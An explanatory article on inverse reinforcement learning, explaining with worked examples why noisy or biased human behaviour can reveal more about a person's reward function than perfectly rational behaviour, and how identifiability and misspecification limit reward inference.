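# When Human Irrationality Helps or Hurts Reward Inference

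## Inferring what people want from what they do

Reward inference is the task of estimating what a person wants from what the person does. A reward function represents these wants by assigning each outcome or action a number, which is higher the more the person wants it. An observer can't see this function directly, so they assume something about how wants lead to behavior and work backwards from the behavior they see. Computer scientists call the main form of the task inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward function and searches for behavior that scores well.

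The practical reason to infer what people want from what they do is that many tasks are easy to do but hard to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. It is difficult to write down exactly how a driver trades off the things they care about, and watching a good driver may be easier. The approach has since been applied at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and of an older, related field in economics, describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

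An engineer could also skip the reward function and have a machine copy the behavior. Copying works until circumstances change. A car that imitates city driving has little guidance on a country road, whereas a car with the reward function behind that driving can work out what to do there. Copying also reproduces the mistakes of the demonstrator (the person, real or simulated, whose behavior the observer watches).

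### One driver, one decision

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane while keeping a forward speed of 1.2 units. Two cars already in that lane travel at 0.8. The driver can merge between them and slow down, or overtake the front car, which in this simulation means going off the road.

Such a situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, here the position, heading and speed of the cars. The driver picks an action, a movement of the steering wheel and the accelerator. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

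Each step also brings a reward, which in the simulation is a weighted sum of several features: a penalty for straying from the target speed, terms for the distance to the middle of each lane, and a term for coming too close to another car. Chan and colleagues fix all the weights except the one on speed, which can be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. This weight is the reward parameter, θ, which the observer tries to infer. A driver with θ = 4 penalizes straying from the target speed eight times as heavily as a driver with θ = 0.5.

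A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each is expected to collect, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 percent of its weight when γ = 0.99, but about 0.1 percent when γ = 0.5.

The best total a driver can expect from state s onward is the value of that state, V(s). It satisfies the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

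V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r_θ(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. r_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for the driver's next step. γ V(s′) is the value of the state where that step ends, discounted once because it is one step ahead. The sum weights each possible next state by its probability, since the driver may not control exactly where the car ends up. The "max" then selects the action with the highest weighted sum.

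V appears on both sides, but the equation can still be solved by repeated substitution. One can start from any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single answer, though slowly when γ is close to 1. Without the "max", the right-hand side gives Q(s, a), the value the driver can expect from taking action a now and acting optimally from then on.

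### How wants turn into actions

Solving the Bellman equation yields the best action for a given reward function. The person may not take that action, so the observer has to assume how the person's behavior depends on what they want. This assumption is a behavior model, which maps each reward function to a policy that gives the probability of each action. Chan and colleagues call it a planner, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call it a model of behavior. Reward inference uses the model to work backward from observed behavior to the reward function. The discussion below considers three kinds of demonstrator.

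A perfectly rational demonstrator always takes the action with the highest Q.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator usually does. This person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person chooses better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection. The probabilities depend on the gap in value between the options. If one of two actions is better by 1 and β is 1, the person chooses it about 73 percent of the time; if the two are equal, the person chooses each half the time. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore rarer than trivial ones. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same formula by assuming that the person chooses perfectly but responds to some considerations the observer cannot see. If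 those considerations vary in a particular way, the choices look random in exactly the way the formula describes.

A systematically biased demonstrator departs from the best action in a consistent direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A bias can sustain this pattern for years, but random error does not produce it. If quitting has the higher value, a Boltzmann-rational smoker with any β above zero abstains more often than not, and enough days of observation will show this. Other biases include myopia (giving later rewards too little weight) and undue optimism about uncertain outcomes. Many biases can be expressed by changing a single term of the Bellman equation.

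Terminology in this area varies slightly. Chan and colleagues call a person irrational if their policy is worse than the best one for at least one possible reward parameter, so a Boltzmann-rational person counts as irrational. The word "bias" is best reserved for systematic departures from the best policy. A person can be both biased and noisy, like the simulated people in the work of Evans and colleagues.

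### From behavior back to reward

An observer with a behavior model can apply Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward parameter before seeing the person's behavior. The observer then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the chance that a person with that parameter would have behaved as observed. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

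To keep the arithmetic small, we can reduce the driver's problem to a single choice between merging, worth 0, and overtaking, worth θ − 5. By overtaking, the driver gains θ for keeping up speed and loses 5 for leaving the road. The four weights come from the simulation, but the 5 is invented. The driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the observer knows this, and the prior is uniform. The observer then sees the driver overtake.

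| Speed weight θ | Prior | Chance of overtaking | Posterior after overtaking | Log loss if this θ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.14 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Overtaking is a mistake for all four drivers, since even θ = 4 is less than the penalty of 5. But it is a much smaller mistake for the driver who cares most about speed, so the observer, who started with equal probability on each driver, now puts 78 percent on θ = 4.

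The last column gives the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer ends up giving to the true reward. Lower is better. An observer who is certain of the true reward scores 0. The baseline is ln 4, about 1.386, which is the score of an observer who has learned nothing and still spreads belief evenly over four candidates.

Three of the four entries are worse than the prior's log loss of 1.386, even though the observer has the right behavior model. These are the rare cases in which a driver with a low weight overtakes by chance and misleads the observer. Averaged over all four drivers and both actions, the log loss is about 1.32, a small improvement on the prior. The improvement is small because these drivers all tend to merge, doing so more than nine times in ten. With a correct behavior model, the average log loss can never be higher than the prior's.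 The reduction equals the mutual information between the reward parameter and behavior, a measure of how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

### Two ways to go wrong

If the same driver were perfectly rational, they would always merge, because overtaking never gives a higher reward at any of the four weights. All the likelihoods would equal 1, so the posterior would equal the prior and the log loss would stay at 1.386 however many trips the observer saw. The reward parameter is not identifiable in this case, meaning that unlimited behavioral data could not determine it, even with the right behavior model, because the driver behaves the same way at every candidate weight.

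Whether behavior identifies a reward function depends on the behavior model and on what the observer already knows or assumes. In the example, a long enough record would identify a Boltzmann-rational driver's weight, because the four overtaking rates in the table differ. This requires knowing β and the penalty for leaving the road. If β is also unknown, doubling every reward and halving β produces exactly the same behavior, so no record can distinguish the two explanations. Lazzati and Metelli make the point for reward functions in general: if the observer places no restriction on them, neither perfect optimality nor either of two common noisy models identifies a single reward function, even when the observer knows the whole policy exactly. A result that some kind of behavior reveals the reward therefore applies only to a particular set of candidate reward functions.

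The other failure is misspecification, where the observer assumes a model of behavior that doesn't match how the person acts. For example, a short-sighted driver with θ = 2 counts only 1.5 of the penalty of 5 for leaving the road, because most of it comes later. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the driver overtakes every time. An observer who still assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 reads each overtaking as strong evidence for θ = 4. After one observation the log loss is 1.99, already worse than the prior. After five in a row, the observer gives the true weight a probability below 0.02 percent, and the log loss rises to about 8.7. More data can thus make the observer steadily more confident in the wrong answer under misspecification, whereas it does nothing when the reward is not identifiable.

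Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give everyday examples of the problem. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that the person wanted a walk. They also explain why such errors can go unnoticed. If a person spends 99 days on a boring task for something important on day 100, a system that infers the person enjoys boring tasks will predict the behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

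These two failures are easy to confuse because both leave the observer without the true reward, but they have different remedies. The short-sighted driver shows how they interact. An observer who knows exactly how short-sighted the driver is can rule out the weights 0.5 and 1 after the first overtaking, since this driver would have merged at those weights. The weights 2 and 4 remain equally likely, so the log loss is ln 2, about 0.69, which is half the loss with the rational driver. The driver's short-sightedness therefore improves this observer's estimate, though it ruins the estimate of an observer who misreads it.

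### Where the idea came from

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that optimal behavior does not determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell (2000) then introduced the field's first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behavior was optimal, and they identified a key difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all actions equally good. As a heuristic, they chose a reward that fit the observed policy and most clearly distinguished it from other policies.

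Real demonstrations are rarely optimal under any simple reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the route choices of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using about 100,000 miles of GPS records. They assumed that the probability of a driver taking a route rises exponentially with its reward, so drivers favor better routes but don't always take the best one. This became the standard assumption about noise in demonstrations. On held-out trips, the most likely route under their model shared about 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that picked the fastest route.

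Cognitive scientists had meanwhile been studying how people infer each other's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared people's guesses about the goals of animated figures moving through simple mazes with those of a Bayesian observer that assumes noisy but rational planning. Evans and colleagues replaced the rational planner in this approach with one that can hold false beliefs or give in to temptation, so that the observer infers preferences and biases together. Rawat and Rust, writing in August 2026, find relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

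Throughout this history, researchers have mostly treated bias as an obstacle. On this view, a rational person would be the ideal demonstrator, and an observer has to correct for the ways real people fall short. Chan and colleagues began with the same expectation. The example of the short-sighted driver, though it uses conveniently chosen numbers, gives some reason to doubt that a perfectly rational person is the best one to learn from.

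## Why perfectly rational choice can hide the reward

An observer can learn something about the speed weight from the short-sighted driver but nothing from the rational one. To find out whether this holds beyond this example, Chan and colleagues measure how much an observer can learn about the reward from any given kind of behavior.

### A limit on what any method can learn

Their measure is built on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. If p(θ) is the observer's prior, the entropy of the reward parameter is H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) ln p(θ). It is 0 when the observer is certain and reaches its maximum, ln |Θ|, when all |Θ| candidates are equally likely. For the driver's four weights that maximum is ln 4, or 1.386. The conditional entropy H(θ | π) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows the person's policy π. Informativeness is the difference between the two:

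I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ | π) is also the average log loss of an observer who has the right behavior model and applies Bayes' rule. No other method can do better, because reporting q when the correct posterior is p raises the expected log loss by Σ p ln(p/q), which is never negative. I(θ; π) is therefore the most by which any method can improve on the prior. An observer who sees only a finite record of actions is worse off still, because the record depends on θ only through the policy.

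A deterministic policy names one action for each state, so with |A| actions and |S| states there are |A|^|S| such policies. Mutual information is symmetric, which means that I(θ; π) also equals H(π) − H(π | θ). If each reward leads to exactly one policy, the last term is zero and informativeness is simply H(π), the variety of the person's behavior across the candidate rewards. This variety can't exceed the logarithm of the number of policies, and the observer can't learn more than there is to know about θ. For deterministic behavior, then:

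I(θ; π) ≤ min( ln |Θ|, |S| ln |A| )

In one set of simulated environments, Chan and colleagues use 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. The states and actions allow 1,024 deterministic policies, more than enough for each reward to have a different one. A rational person may leave most of these policies unused, since any two rewards with the same best policy produce the same behavior.

Rational behavior can also reach the ceiling on information, though. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study an observer who knows the reward but treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning the optimal policy gives this observer exactly |S| log |A| of information about the environment. If one policy is optimal in an environment, any other policy can be made optimal by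 exchanging the effects of the two policies' actions wherever they differ. Since this works for any pair of policies, every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

The same symmetry applies to rewards. If there is one state and the observer thinks each action is equally likely to be the best, a single rational choice gives the full ln |A| nats of information about the reward. In the merging example, all four candidate weights make merging the best action, so the observer could have predicted the choice and learns nothing from it. A rational choice reveals less about the reward when more of the candidate rewards have the same best action.

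### A person who behaves like a code

Chan and colleagues first use a constructed example to show how much rational and irrational behavior can differ in what they reveal about the reward. Every state offers the same actions. One of them, a*, gives a reward of θ, and the others give zero. The value of θ is a whole number between 1 and |A|^|S|, with each value equally likely. Since θ is always positive, a rational person takes a* in every state whatever θ is. The entropy of the policy, H(π), is therefore zero, and the observer learns nothing about θ.

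If we number all the deterministic policies, we can imagine a person with reward θ who follows policy number θ. Each reward then has its own policy, so an observer with the numbered list can identify θ exactly. The policy gives the observer ln |Θ| = |S| ln |A| of information about the reward, which is the maximum possible.

With two states and two actions, for instance, a person with θ = 3 might take a* in the first state but not in the second, only because θ is 3. Nobody acts like this, and Chan and colleagues call the example contrived, but it shows that rational behavior is not the most informative behavior possible. Earlier researchers had studied demonstrators who try to be informative, but these demonstrators face a harder problem than a rational person does because they have to think about the observer as well as the task. It would be more useful if some ordinary human failing made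 behavior more informative by accident.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Boltzmann rationality sometimes does. Chan and colleagues prove this with a single state and two actions, one worth θ and the other worth 0. Whatever the person does, they end up back in the same state, so the future adds the same amount to both actions and the gap in value is just θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the first action with probability

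p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

The table shows this probability for four values of θ, along with the corresponding probabilities for a perfectly rational person and a person who makes a mistake 10 percent of the time regardless of the stakes.

| θ | Perfectly rational | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 | Slips 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
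| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The rational person always takes the first action, so I(θ; π) = 0. The Boltzmann-rational person has a different probability for each θ, and an observer who knows β can invert the formula: θ = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)). If p is 0.73, the logarithm is about 1, and dividing by β = 0.5 gives θ = 2. The observer learns θ exactly, so I(θ; π) = ln 4. The same argument works for any number of candidates, which is why Chan and colleagues describe Boltzmann-rational behavior as arbitrarily more informative than rational behavior.

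Even the person whose actions encode the reward couldn't match this. With one state and two actions, there are only two deterministic policies, so deterministic behavior can reveal at most ln 2 (about 0.693) nats of information about the reward. That limit doesn't apply to probabilistic policies, because there are infinitely many of them.

Randomness in a person's choices can reveal the size of θ. In the economists' model, choices look random because of considerations the observer cannot see, not because of mistakes. In each choice, the person weighs θ against a random consideration, and the observer knows how large such considerations tend to be. If they often outweigh θ, then θ is small. Without such considerations, the person's choices would show only that θ is greater than zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the maximum-entropy model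 from machine learning yield exactly the same policy when their scales match, so they cannot be distinguished from behavior alone.

The last column of the table shows that noise does not always help. A person who slips at a fixed rate is noisy but reveals nothing about the size of θ. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about people who say which of two courses of action is better. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Boltzmann-noisy comparisons, repeated often enough, also reveal how far apart the options are in value, because the error rate depends on that distance. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

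The observer also has to know β to recover the size of θ, because behavior depends only on the product βθ. Without knowing β, the observer learns only that θ is positive, which the rational person's choices would also have revealed. With more than two actions, the observer can still recover the rewards up to a common scale without knowing β. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 3 more than a third, the log-odds of choosing them over the third are in the ratio 1 to 3 for any β.

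### How many choices it takes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, which would require an unlimited record of choices. With β = 0.5 and the four values of θ equally likely, seeing only one choice lowers the average log loss from 1.386 to about 1.360, less than 2 percent of the reduction from knowing the full policy.

Statisticians measure the information that one observation carries about a continuous parameter by its Fisher information. To calculate it, ask how much the log-probability of what the person did would change if θ were slightly larger. If the person took the first action, the log-probability is ln p and it changes at the rate β(1 − p). If the person took the second, it changes at the rate −βp. Squaring both rates and weighting each by how often it occurs gives

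p · β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · β²p² = β² p(1 − p)

After n choices, the typical error in the estimate of θ is about 1 divided by the square root of n times this quantity.

| β | Chance of the worse action when θ = 1 | Information per choice, θ = 1 | Information per choice, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.0004 |
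| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | practically 0 |

At θ = 1, the information each choice gives about θ peaks near β = 2.4 and falls on both sides. When β is very low, the person chooses almost at random and θ barely affects the odds. The odds do depend on θ when β is very high, but the observer rarely sees a mistake. At β = 10, the person takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. To estimate θ to within about 0.5, an observer needs roughly 70 choices at β = 0.5, 9 at β = 2.4 and 880 at β = 10.

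The best β depends on θ. A person's choices are most informative when βθ is about 2.4, which means the person picks the better action about 92 percent of the time, whatever the value of θ. A person with β = 2.4 is ideal for measuring θ = 1 but nearly useless for measuring θ = 4, where the best β is 0.6. This makes it hard for an observer to choose whom to learn from, because the right choice depends on θ, which the observer is trying to find.

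In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) address this by having the learner change whom it asks as it learns. The learner asks people, called teachers, which of two items they prefer, and it knows each teacher's rationality, β. They prove that with enough random questions the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward as long as each β is positive and finite. The proof fails when β is zero or infinite. In their simulation, the learner estimates how much weight to give a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans. It has 21 teachers, with β spread evenly between 0 and 4, and for each of 100 questions it picks the teacher whose answer should help most. It starts with highly rational teachers and gradually moves to less rational ones, which works better than always asking the most rational teacher.

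The reason for that sequence also limits when noise helps. At the start, the learner doesn't know which of two restaurants is better, and a rational teacher reveals this in one answer. Once the order is clear, the learner still has to find the size of the gap, and the mistakes become useful. The two-action example begins at this later stage because every candidate θ is positive. If the candidates had been −1 and 1, a single rational choice would have revealed θ completely, while a noisy person would have needed many choices.

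The form of the evidence also matters. A full demonstration can reveal more than a comparison between two options, since the person has implicitly chosen it from everything they could have done. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that this holds for highly rational people, but that comparisons gain an advantage as people become less rational. A noisy person who is free to do anything may well do something that fits many rewards equally well, and a well-chosen comparison excludes those uninformative options.

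### What noisy behavior leaves open

The two-action case is easy because only one number is unknown. In a larger problem, where any transition between states may carry any reward, even a complete record of Boltzmann-rational behavior doesn't fully determine the reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that if the observer knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, exactly two kinds of change to the reward function leave the behavior unchanged.

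One is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state (0 for a state where everything ends) and change the reward for going from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives γΦ(s′) on arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving one step later. Discounted back to the time of arrival, that loss is γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Only the loss of Φ for the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the person does next. Every action in a given state therefore loses the same amount of value, so the gaps between actions and the Boltzmann probabilities don't change.

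*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an everyday example of the ambiguity, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. Suppose that liking B means a reward of 1 for each step spent in B, and disliking A means a reward of −1 for each step spent in A. The second reward function is the first minus 1 everywhere. With γ = 0.9, this difference is potential shaping with Φ = 10 in both places, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Watching the person move, for however long, therefore cannot show which description is right.

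The other change, redistribution over next states, moves reward between the states an action can lead to while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, an action might lead to either of two states with equal chance. Rewards of 1 and 1 for those states average 1, and so do rewards of 101 and −99. The person evaluates the action by its average, so both pairs of rewards produce the same behavior.

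For the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality with the same ambiguity, the fitting rewards have an explicit formula. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. They are precisely the functions

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)]

where λ is the noise scale, which plays the role of 1/β, f is any function of the state, and the expectation runs over the next state s′. The first term comes straight from the observed behavior once λ is known. The rest is potential shaping under another name. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, with the proviso that behavior says nothing about situations that practically never occur.

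Economists remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, an approach Kang traces to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 work. This assumption determines f, and therefore the whole reward function. The two-action example already has an anchor, the action worth 0.

Optimal behavior narrows down the reward function far less than Boltzmann-rational behavior does. Skalse and colleagues show that one can construct a reward function that fits an optimal policy by assigning any value at all to each state, then choosing rewards so that the best actions deliver exactly that value and all other actions deliver less. How much less doesn't matter, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes reveal the size of this gap. An optimal person may also never enter large parts of the environment, so an observer who only watches learns little about the rewards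 there. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action sometimes and so, given time, visits every state they can reach.

### When the missing information matters

Whether this is a problem depends on what the observer wants the reward for. An observer who wants only the best policy in the same environment just needs to know which actions a rational person considers best, since those actions are the best policy. Ranking all policies requires more information about the reward. An engineer may well need that ranking, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy and the engineer must then compare imperfect ones.

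Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant. Boltzmann-rational behavior determines the reward up to the first two transformations, so it also determines the ranking. An error in the rationality parameter β only rescales the inferred reward, so it does not change the ranking either.

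Optimal behavior generally doesn't determine the reward. Suppose three actions are worth 3, w and 0, where w is either 1 or 2. A rational person takes the first action in both cases. Now compare two suboptimal policies: always taking the second action, which is worth w, or tossing a coin between the first and third, which is worth 1.5. Always taking the second action is better if w = 2 and worse if w = 1, so we can't tell from the rational person's behavior which policy is better. We could tell by watching a Boltzmann-rational person, who would take the second action more often when w = 2.

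Skalse and Abate find that optimal behavior always determines the ranking of policies in one kind of environment, which has a single state and two actions. Chan and colleagues use this same setting to show that rational behavior can be completely uninformative. In their example, the rational person's behavior shows that θ is positive, so a policy is better the more often it takes the first action. The observer still lacks ln |Θ| of information about θ, but that information could not change any decision.

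Chan and colleagues answer this objection with a two-state case in which the environment changes. Arriving in state 1 gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to |Θ|. Arriving in state 2 gives a reward of 0 after action 1 and −1 after action 2. At first, action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. The rational person takes action 1 whatever θ is, so their choices reveal nothing about it, while the Boltzmann-rational person's error rate again reveals θ exactly.

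Then the transition probabilities change. Action 1 now always leads to state 2 and pays 0. Action 2 leads to state 1 with probability 2/(2i + 1) and otherwise to state 2, where i is a whole number that labels the new environment. The average payment for action 2 is

(2θ − (2i − 1)) / (2i + 1)

which is positive if θ is at least i and negative if θ is smaller. With i = 3, for example, action 2 pays 1/7 on average when θ = 3 and −1/7 when θ = 2. Each new environment tests whether θ has reached a certain level, and a machine that has to act well in all of them needs to know θ exactly.

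A machine that had copied the rational person would keep taking action 1 and earn nothing. If θ = 4 and i = 1, action 2 would have earned it an average of 7/3 per step. Inferring the reward from the rational person wouldn't have helped either, because that person's behavior never depended on θ. The machine could get the information it needs about θ only from the person who made mistakes.

The example depends on the observer already knowing everything about the reward function except one number. Skalse and Abate show that without such knowledge, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be useful in another, even if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational and the environments differ only slightly. One cause is redistribution. Rewards of 101 and −99 average 1 when both next states are equally likely, just like rewards of 1 and 1. If the odds shift to 60–40 in favor of the first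 state, the average becomes 21, and if they shift the other way it becomes −19, while the rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1. A small change in the odds would therefore badly mislead an observer who had settled on the wrong pair. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor, after which the amounts that potential shaping adds and subtracts no longer cancel.

One remedy is to rule out such strange rewards from the start, as Chan and colleagues do by allowing only θ to vary. Another is to watch the person in more than one environment. A Boltzmann-rational person with rewards of 101 and −99 would behave differently if the odds changed to 60–40, so the observer could discard one of the two explanations. Cao and colleagues showed that combining environments can shrink the set of rewards that fit. Skalse and colleagues consider this more promising than combining different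 kinds of data from a single environment, because most of those kinds leave similar questions open.

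## Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues proved that mistakes can reveal a reward, using environments they had built for that purpose. To test whether familiar human biases have the same effect elsewhere, they simulated people with eight biases and gave the observer an exact description of each.

They say they would ideally have studied real people. But an experimenter can't assign someone a bias, and most people have a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists have yet to discover. Nobody can check a real person's reward function, either. Participants could write down what they wanted, and an observer could try to recover it from their behavior, but the written answers might be biased too. An experimenter who misjudged how they were biased would score the observer against the wrong answers. In a simulation, the programmer sets the true reward and can see exactly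 how much probability the observer gives it.

Psychologists can partly avoid this problem by creating situations in which they can assume they already know the preference or the bias, as Chan describes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a 2026 retrospective on a different project. For example, they might assume that the students in a study want to earn as many dollars as possible. That may be reasonable for money, but it doesn't help with rewards that nobody can state in advance, which are the ones an observer most needs to infer.

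### Eight changes to one equation

People have far more biases than anyone could simulate, and psychologists have described some only in words. Chan and colleagues try to cover the range by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time: the max, the transition probabilities, the reward, the sum or the discounting. Each altered equation has a number that sets how strong the bias is. In the table, P, r and V′ are short for P(s′ | s, a), r_θ(s, a, s′) and V(s′), and the sums run over the next state s′.

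| Bias | Value of state s | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None (rational) | max_a Σ P (r + γV′) | Takes the best action, with correct beliefs |
| Boltzmann rationality | Boltz_a Σ P (r + γV′) | Usually takes the better action; β sets how reliably |
| Illusion of control | max_a Σ Pₙ (r + γV′), with Pₙ ∝ Pⁿ | Misjudges how predictable the outcomes of actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | max_a Σ P_ω (r + γV′), with P_ω ∝ P exp(ω(r + γV′)) | Thinks good outcomes likelier than they are (ω above 0) or less likely (ω below 0) |
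| Prospect bias | max_a Σ P (f(r) + γV′), with f(r) = ln(1 + r) for gains and −c ln(1 − r) for losses | Responds weakly to large amounts and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal bias | max_a Σ P max(r, (1 − α)r + αV′) | Judges an experience by its most intense moment |
| Low discount factor | max_a Σ P (r + γV′), with γ below the true 0.99 | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Short horizon | The rational equation, applied only h times from a starting guess of V = 0 | Ignores everything more than h steps ahead |
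| Hyperbolic discounting | max_a Σ P (r + V′) / (1 + kV′) | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The Boltzmann operator replaces the maximum with a weighted average, in which an action worth x has a weight proportional to exp(βx). If β is 1 and the two available actions are worth 1 and 0, the simulated person values the state at 0.73 rather than 1, because they will sometimes take the worse action.

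Illusion of control and optimism change what the person believes, but the world still follows P. If an action succeeds 80 percent of the time, a person with n = 2 believes it succeeds 94 percent of the time, which is an illusion of control in the usual sense. Values of n below 1 have the opposite effect, and a person with n = 0.1 puts the chance of success at about 53 percent. An optimist's error depends on how much better one outcome is than another. If two outcomes are equally likely and one is better by 1, a person with ω = 3.16 gives the better one a 96 percent chance. If it is better by only 0.1, they give it 58 percent.

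Prospect bias is named after prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people evaluate gains and losses. With c = 2, a gain of 4 counts as about 1.6 and a loss of 4 as about −3.2. The extremal person neglects duration. At α = 1, a reward of 3 followed by a reward of 5 is worth 5 rather than 8, and adding a reward of 4 would not change the total. At α = 0, this person cares only about the next reward.

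Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a reward of 10 is worth 5 after one step of delay, 3.3 after two and 2.5 after three. The first step removes half of the value, and the third removes only a quarter of what is left. A low discount factor instead removes the same fraction at every step.

Six of the eight biases have a setting that makes the simulated person rational or very nearly so, such as ω = 0 for optimism. Prospect bias and extremal bias have no such setting. In prospect bias, for example, the logarithm compresses large rewards even when c = 1.

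### Twenty random environments

The first experiment uses 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state can lead to two next states, with random probabilities. Three of the states give a reward when the person leaves them, and the other states give 0. Each of the three rewards can take four values, so there are 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who has learned nothing has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16.

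In each trial, the program draws a true reward function, solves the altered Bellman equation for it and simulates a person acting on the solution for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer solves the same altered equation for all 64 candidate reward functions and applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions. Chan and colleagues repeated this ten times from each state that has no reward. The observer's calculation is exact, so any difference in log loss between two kinds of people must come from how they behave.

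With enough steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person. The advantage grew with the number of steps. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

The second of these, despite its name, is nearly the reverse of what psychologists call the illusion of control. A person with n = 0.1 treats uncertain outcomes as close to a coin toss and so underestimates their control over events. The result is therefore not evidence that people who overestimate their control reveal more about what they want.

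Many other settings gave worse results than rational behavior, especially at the extremes. Some of these failures follow from the design. The reward for leaving a state doesn't depend on the person's action, so someone who cares only about the next reward (h = 1, or γ = 0) has no reason to prefer either action in any state. They behave the same way under all 64 candidates, so the observer's log loss stays at 4.16 however long the record is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0 acts at random, which is equally uninformative.

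Chan and colleagues supported the comparison with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ more than chance would explain. They took the best setting of each bias at 30 steps and found that every bias except prospect bias improved on the rational person (p < 0.001). The test used more than 800,000 data points, enough to make even a tiny difference statistically significant, but they all came from the same 20 environments.

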